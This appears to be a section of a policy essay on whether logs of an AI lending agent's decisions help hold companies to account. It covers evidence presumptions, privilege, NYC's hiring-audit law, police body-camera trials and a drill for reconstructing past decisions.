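Rule 707 would matter if the lender used a language model to analyse its log and offered the model's output about the cause as evidence. Models still often identify the wrong step as the cause in a long log, so a court should exclude such output unless replays supported it. Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer such output without an expert whom the other side could question. That worry seems fair, because nobody can cross-examine the model.

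### Why a company might record less

Good records help a company defend itself when it has done nothing wrong, but make it more likely to lose when it was at fault. Suppose 100 refused applicants sue a lender that was at fault in 20 of the cases. If the applicants have the burden of proof and the lender kept no useful records, perhaps five of them win. With full records, all 20 can win, so the lender loses four times as many cases.

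Now suppose that courts presume the lender was at fault whenever it can't produce a record, and that it would lose 60 of the 100 cases without one. Keeping records now cuts its losses from 60 cases to 20. If $f$ is the share of cases in which the company is at fault and $q$ is the share it would lose without records, recording pays when

$$f < q.$$

These numbers are invented, but the inequality shows the weakness of relying on presumptions alone. A company at fault in 70 of its 100 cases would still do better to keep no records and lose 60. Making the companies most often at fault keep records would take a stronger penalty or a direct order.

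In August 2013 the Post Office's outside barrister, Simon Clarke, wrote that he had been told of an instruction to destroy the minutes of weekly calls about Horizon's faults. As he understood it, someone had advised that the Post Office would not have to disclose anything it did not minute. Clarke told the Post Office that it had a duty to record and retain such material.

A company can also write down its findings and claim that they are privileged, so the other side has no right to see them. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers and, in America, much of what a company prepares for litigation. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the $1,400 in the log isn't privileged, but a memo to the lender's lawyer explaining how the fault happened may be. Courts sometimes reject such claims. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over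 an outside security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found from more than 60 interviews that lawyers who run breach investigations often tell the technical investigators to avoid written reports or leave out recommendations, so the company may learn less from its own breach. The same would probably happen with AI incidents. Two law firms have published different advice on the Product Liability Directive. Matheson tells companies to preserve key evidence, while Reed Smith advises them to review their retention practices and protect privileged analysis, and warns that many EU countries don't extend privilege to in-house lawyers.

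#### Possible remedies

European equality law offers a good precedent for presumptions against companies that lack records. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer paid individual supplements in a way that left employees unable to tell why their pay differed. The Court of Justice held that once women had shown that they earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. The same reasoning would suit a lender that can't explain why its AI agent refused loans. The presumption could be harsh on a small company that lost its records in a fire, so courts should let defendants rebut it with other evidence.

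Legal protection for reports removes some of the fear of writing down what went wrong. Under a 2005 American law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations, and claimants generally can't obtain those analyses. Claimants can still get the patient's original medical record. An equivalent law for AI could protect a developer's frank account of why the agent misread payslips while leaving the trace open to disclosure. Protecting the trace as well would deprive claimants of the evidence they need most.

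The most direct remedy would be to require companies to record specific fields. This works even on a company that expects to lose, as long as the penalty for leaving a field out exceeds the cost of the claims it avoids. But lawmakers have to choose the fields in advance, and the EU's logging rules show how reluctant they are to do so. It would probably be best to require a short list of fields, including the arguments of every tool call that feeds a consequential decision, and to have courts presume against any company that can't produce them. The law could then protect internal analysis fairly generously, since claimants would have the facts without it.

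### The loan case with and without the record

Suppose the applicant borrowed elsewhere after the refusal, paid $45 a month more for three years, a loss of $1,620, and now sues the lender.

If she lives in the EU, her best claim is under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and entitles people to compensation for damage caused by violations. With a full record, the lender has to disclose that it took her monthly income to be $1,400. It might argue that using the lowest payslip was a cautious credit judgement rather than an error. The saved lending rules would settle that by showing whether the lender meant the agent to average the payslips. The investigator's replays are strong evidence that the figure caused the refusal. The bureau is no longer part of the case, because the stranger's debt never reached the tool. The lender and the developer can argue between themselves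 about the instructions and the model update.

Even without the two figures, her case against the lender is stronger than it first appeared. Under the GDPR, the lender must be able to show that it complied with the accuracy rule. Both explanations of the failed check involve the lender using wrong information about her, either a stranger's debt or only one of her three payslips. She may therefore succeed against the lender without knowing which explanation is right. The lender might claim that it refused her because of something else in her file, and she would have little evidence to disprove that. If she does succeed, the lender will struggle to recover what it pays her from anyone else, because it can't prove whether the bureau or the developer was at fault.

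Even a full record that proves exactly what the agent did might not help an American applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and requires accurate reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't forbid misreading a payslip. If the lender's notice cited insufficient income, it accurately stated why she was refused, even though the agent had misread her payslip. She would need evidence of intentional discrimination, or a state law that gives her more protection.

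Without the record, the lender could not prove that the stated reason was right, but she would bear the burden of proving it wrong. She could ask the court to subpoena the tool supplier, which might have the $1,400 figure in its own log, but she would be paying lawyers and experts to pursue a claim for $1,620.

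## Checking whether record-keeping holds anyone to account

A lender can record all its AI agent's decisions perfectly and never correct a wrong one. To find out whether anyone uses the records to hold people to account, evaluators have to check what happened after the records were read, for example whether the lender reversed refusals, compensated applicants or fixed the agent.

Suppose the agent misread the payslips of 400 applicants and refused them all. The lender could count how many got as far as a remedy:

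| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| The lender holds a full record of the wrong refusal | 400 |
| Its investigation identifies the applicant | 360 |
| It tells the applicant about the mistake | 300 |
| The applicant asks for a new decision | 90 |
| The applicant gets a loan or compensation | 72 |

The lender could truthfully report that it had recorded 100% of these decisions, even though only 18% of the applicants got anything. Most of the others missed out because the lender waited for them to ask, so it would do more good by reopening the applications itself than by adding fields to the log.

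The table doesn't show that the records caused the 72 remedies, because some applicants might have won by sending in their payslips. The lender could test this by giving staff the full trace for a random half of its complaints and only the usual file for the rest. If staff found 30 errors in 200 complaints with the trace and 12 in 200 without it, the trace would clearly be helping. Staff could then recheck the second group with the full trace so that nobody lost out.

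### Why records may change nothing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people often mistake seeing a system for understanding or governing it. They describe ten limitations of transparency, one of which is that it may have no connection to power. An organisation can then carry on after its misconduct comes to light, and the public only becomes more cynical.

An organisation that discloses too much information can also hide important facts among unimportant ones. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) make this point in *Managing Opacity*, where they question whether visibility makes organisations behave more responsibly. If a regulator asked about one refusal and the lender sent a full day's traces, the regulator would have about 300 million words to read.

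The Horizon scandal partly supports Ananny and Crawford, because Fujitsu's log of known errors didn't help the subpostmasters for years. But it is also the best reply to them, because the log helped to discredit the system behind hundreds of convictions once a court could make the Post Office hand it over. A forum can gain power years after a decision, when it is too late to create the evidence.

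Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a different objection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that audits can reassure people whether or not they reveal anything. When an audit fails, the usual response is to call for more auditing. An auditor could confirm, without opening a trace, that the lender has a logging policy, that the software produces logs and that a manager signs a form every quarter, but these checks would miss the payslip fault.

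An experiment on factory pollution suggests that whether records hold anyone to account depends on how they are audited. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes what happened when some factories were randomly selected for a different system. Their auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other people repeated some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A lender could copy all three changes, although an agent's decision is much harder to repeat than a smokestack reading.

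Power also worried that people would change their work to make it easier to audit. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* similarly argues that some experts may record a reason that isn't their real one, while others may act only on reasons the public can understand and so stop using the expertise they were hired for. A loan officer might sense from long experience that a recommendation to refuse a loan is wrong. If the software accepts an override only with a reason from a fixed list, confirming the refusal is easier. The lender can reduce this risk by letting officers override recommendations first and discussing a sample of their reasons later.

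#### The loan officer as crumple zone

Records can also help a company blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) looked at accidents involving automated systems and found that the nearest human operator tended to be blamed, despite having limited knowledge or control. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame to protect the technology.

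In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car showed the safety driver repeatedly looking down before the crash. Federal investigators found that the software hadn't correctly identified the pedestrian and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The investigators had good evidence about both the company and the driver, but only the driver received a criminal sentence.

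The loan officer is in a similar position, because the log has the officer's name next to the confirmation. Suppose the lender employs 20 officers to review 10,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Each officer must review 500, which leaves about 58 seconds for an application with three payslips and a credit report. If the log records the confirmation but not the workload, the refusal looks like one careless person's mistake.

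The remedy is to record more about the people who set the officer's conditions. If the trace shows what was on the screen, how many cases were waiting and who set the daily target, the officer has a defence they would not have had without records. Elish's argument is about misplaced blame, but sometimes the nearest human is at fault, and the same evidence would count against an officer who had ten minutes, saw all three payslips and ignored them.

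### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried making companies produce records about AI, and other people have checked the results. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, but the city's law sets no minimum.

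For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits in the autumn of 2023, as if they were applying for jobs, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

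The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether their tools do. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result.

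Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the search began. When companies can choose which records to publish, those records may make the tools look fairer than they are.

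The researchers still think the law does some good, because it makes employers measure what their hiring tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That is a change in conduct, but nobody knows whether it made the company's hiring fairer.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

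This comparison is the most useful evidence in the episode because different people reviewed the same documents. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It wouldn't have helped for companies to publish more, because the department was missing most of the problems in what they had already published.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether its system was catching them. A lender that cites a low number of complaints as evidence that its agent works well should first submit a test complaint to check that complaints get through.

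### What police body cameras changed

Body cameras are a useful comparison because police departments have tested them in randomised trials. The Lab @ DC, a research team in Washington's city government, worked with the police to assign officers at random to wear a camera or not. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, followed 2,224 officers for at least seven months. The cameras' effects on the use of force, complaints from the public and court outcomes were very small, and chance could easily have produced them.

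The trial may have missed some effects. Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect* notes that officers without cameras may have behaved differently when a colleague nearby was wearing one, which would shrink the measured difference. The researchers also relied on official data, so they couldn't count force that nobody reported.

In 2020 Lum, Koper, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of police body cameras for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social research. They found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints tended to fall, but it wasn't clear whether officers were behaving better or people had become less willing to complain. They also found tentative signs that cameras reduced force when officers had less choice about turning them on and off.

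These trials are good evidence against the idea that recording people is enough to improve their conduct. They are much weaker evidence on whether a record helps someone who has already been harmed, because one video could settle a dispute over an arrest without affecting the average across 2,224 officers. The trials also gave cameras to police who already wrote reports, whereas an AI agent without logs may leave almost no record of what it did.

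Recording could also have a larger effect on AI systems than on police if it led a developer to update its system, because one update can change every later loan decision, whereas a police force has to change the habits of thousands of officers. Trials of police cameras cannot show whether recording would lead a developer to make that update.

The finding about discretion is probably the one that applies best to the lender. If the lender's staff can switch off detailed logging when the system is busy, they may lose the records from the days when officers had the least time.

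### A reconstruction drill

An organisation can't reconstruct decisions made by a system it doesn't know it has. City & State (2026) reports on a state audit that found New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented more AI tools than any before it. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI.

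It is better to have someone try to reconstruct a decision than to ask managers whether they could, because asking mostly measures their confidence. Wijk and colleagues' random check of the Hugging Face attackers' messages, a test of this kind, suggested that even a leading AI company's transcripts were missing nearly a tenth of the activity on the message board.

A lender could run a drill like this:

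1. Draw 60 past decisions at random from a list that doesn't depend on the log, such as the letters the lender posted. A decision that nobody logged can then still turn up in the sample.
2. Give each decision's reference number to somebody who has never worked on the agent. That person may use the stored records but may not ask the engineers for help.
3. Have them answer the same questions every time: what the agent saw, what it did, which versions ran, who authorised it and what the officer did.
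4. Check the answers against evidence from elsewhere, such as the tool supplier's log. Count a wrong answer as a failure, and a missing one too.

Some of the decisions should have records near the end of their retention period. Last week's records are much easier to use, because the software that reads them hasn't changed and a colleague may remember the case. The lender can also include a few invented applications whose full history it knows, so that it has something to compare the records with when no second log exists.

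Suppose all 60 reconstructions succeed. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 decisions, it means the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all its decisions would fail. A single failure among the 60 raises that limit to just under 8%.

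For a lender making 10,000 decisions a day, a 5% failure rate would still leave 500 a day that nobody could explain. To lower the limit to 1%, the lender would need 300 successful reconstructions in a row. At half an hour each, roughly the pace of the Who&When experts, 60 reconstructions would take 30 hours and 300 would take 150, and a lender of this size can manage either.

The average can also hide a group for whom the records are much worse. If 2% of applicants have uneven pay, there is a 30% chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them. The lender should draw a separate sample for any group it has reason to worry about.

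Suppose the drill includes the lender's refusal of the applicant. The reader finds the $1,400 that the agent passed to the tool, the version numbers and the officer's confirmation after 50 seconds. The instructions contain the line "be cautious about uneven income", and the approval record lists its approver as "product team". The lender can't identify the person who approved the line, so the reconstruction fails on authority even though every technical field is present.

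### Signs of failure

A drill shows whether the evidence exists. Other problems appear only in how people at the company use that evidence. Most of these problems also have innocent explanations, which somebody needs to rule out.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the logs | See who opened them in the past year and what they did next | Software checks them and has raised no alerts |
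| Nobody in particular answers for a decision | Ask who approved one instruction or limit | The person has left, and a named successor has taken over |
| Reviewers never overrule the agent | Give them invented cases with known errors | The agent is very accurate |
| The company answers a question about one case with a dashboard | Ask again for that case's trace | The trace contains someone else's data, which the company can redact |

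Suppose 2% of the agent's recommendations are wrong. An officer who reviews 500 in a day will see ten wrong ones on average, so an officer who confirms all 500 has probably missed some errors. The lender can estimate how many errors an officer misses by adding 20 invented applications, each with a misread payslip, to the officer's queue. An officer who catches three of them is catching about 15% of such errors. If the lender tells a court that a human reviews every refusal, it should also give that figure.

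Setting a target for overruling would make things worse. Officers told to overrule 2% of recommendations would do so, probably in whichever cases were quickest to write up.

Dashboards are harder to object to because they usually contain true and useful information. But a regulator that accepts a dashboard in place of an explanation lets the company choose which question to answer. For example, a chart may show that the lender logged 99.9% of its decisions and that refusals were steady all year, but the applicant can't learn from those figures why the lender refused her.

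### What a forum needs besides records

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. The Comptroller's review supports this claim, since the city's department had the audits but missed most of the potential problems. A forum in Bovens's sense needs access to the records, the expertise to understand them, enough time and the power to impose consequences.

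Access has to include records the company would prefer not to show. Employers in New York could withhold an unfavourable audit, and according to *Null Compliance* the law gave the department no power of its own to look for one. The forum should choose which cases it sees, because a company that picks the sample can leave out the cases that reflect badly on it.

A regulator doesn't need every kind of expertise on its own staff. The department in New York could have asked the city's technology office for help, and the Comptroller's staff found more problems without building a hiring tool. Someone who can read a payslip and follow a short trace could probably check the refused loan, but replaying the agent's decision takes a specialist.

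If a European regulator takes seven months to start examining a complaint, a lender that keeps its logs for the six-month minimum may already have lawfully deleted them. A forum with a backlog should therefore order the records preserved on the day a complaint arrives, even if nobody can read them until the following year.

The penalty for hiding evidence also has to be larger than the likely cost of disclosing it. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so an employer with a bad audit may find it cheaper to risk the fine than to publish the audit.

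The same city department has since shown what a better-equipped forum can do. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists that the department announced in September 2026. That month the department also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, with $115 million going to more than 260,000 workers, an average of about $440 each. DoorDash must also support a platform where workers can send details of their trips directly to the department, giving it a source of records that the company doesn't control. The case wasn't about hiring tools, so it doesn't show that Local Law 144 now works.

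In the loan case, these resources belong to different people. The applicant knows her own income but can't see the trace. The lender's complaints staff can see it, but they work for the lender. A court could order the lender to hand over the trace and pay her, but the cost would make little sense for a loss of $1,620. An independent ombudsman would suit a claim of this size much better. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, is free for consumers, can require a lender to produce its file, and can order compensation that binds the lender if the consumer accepts the decision.
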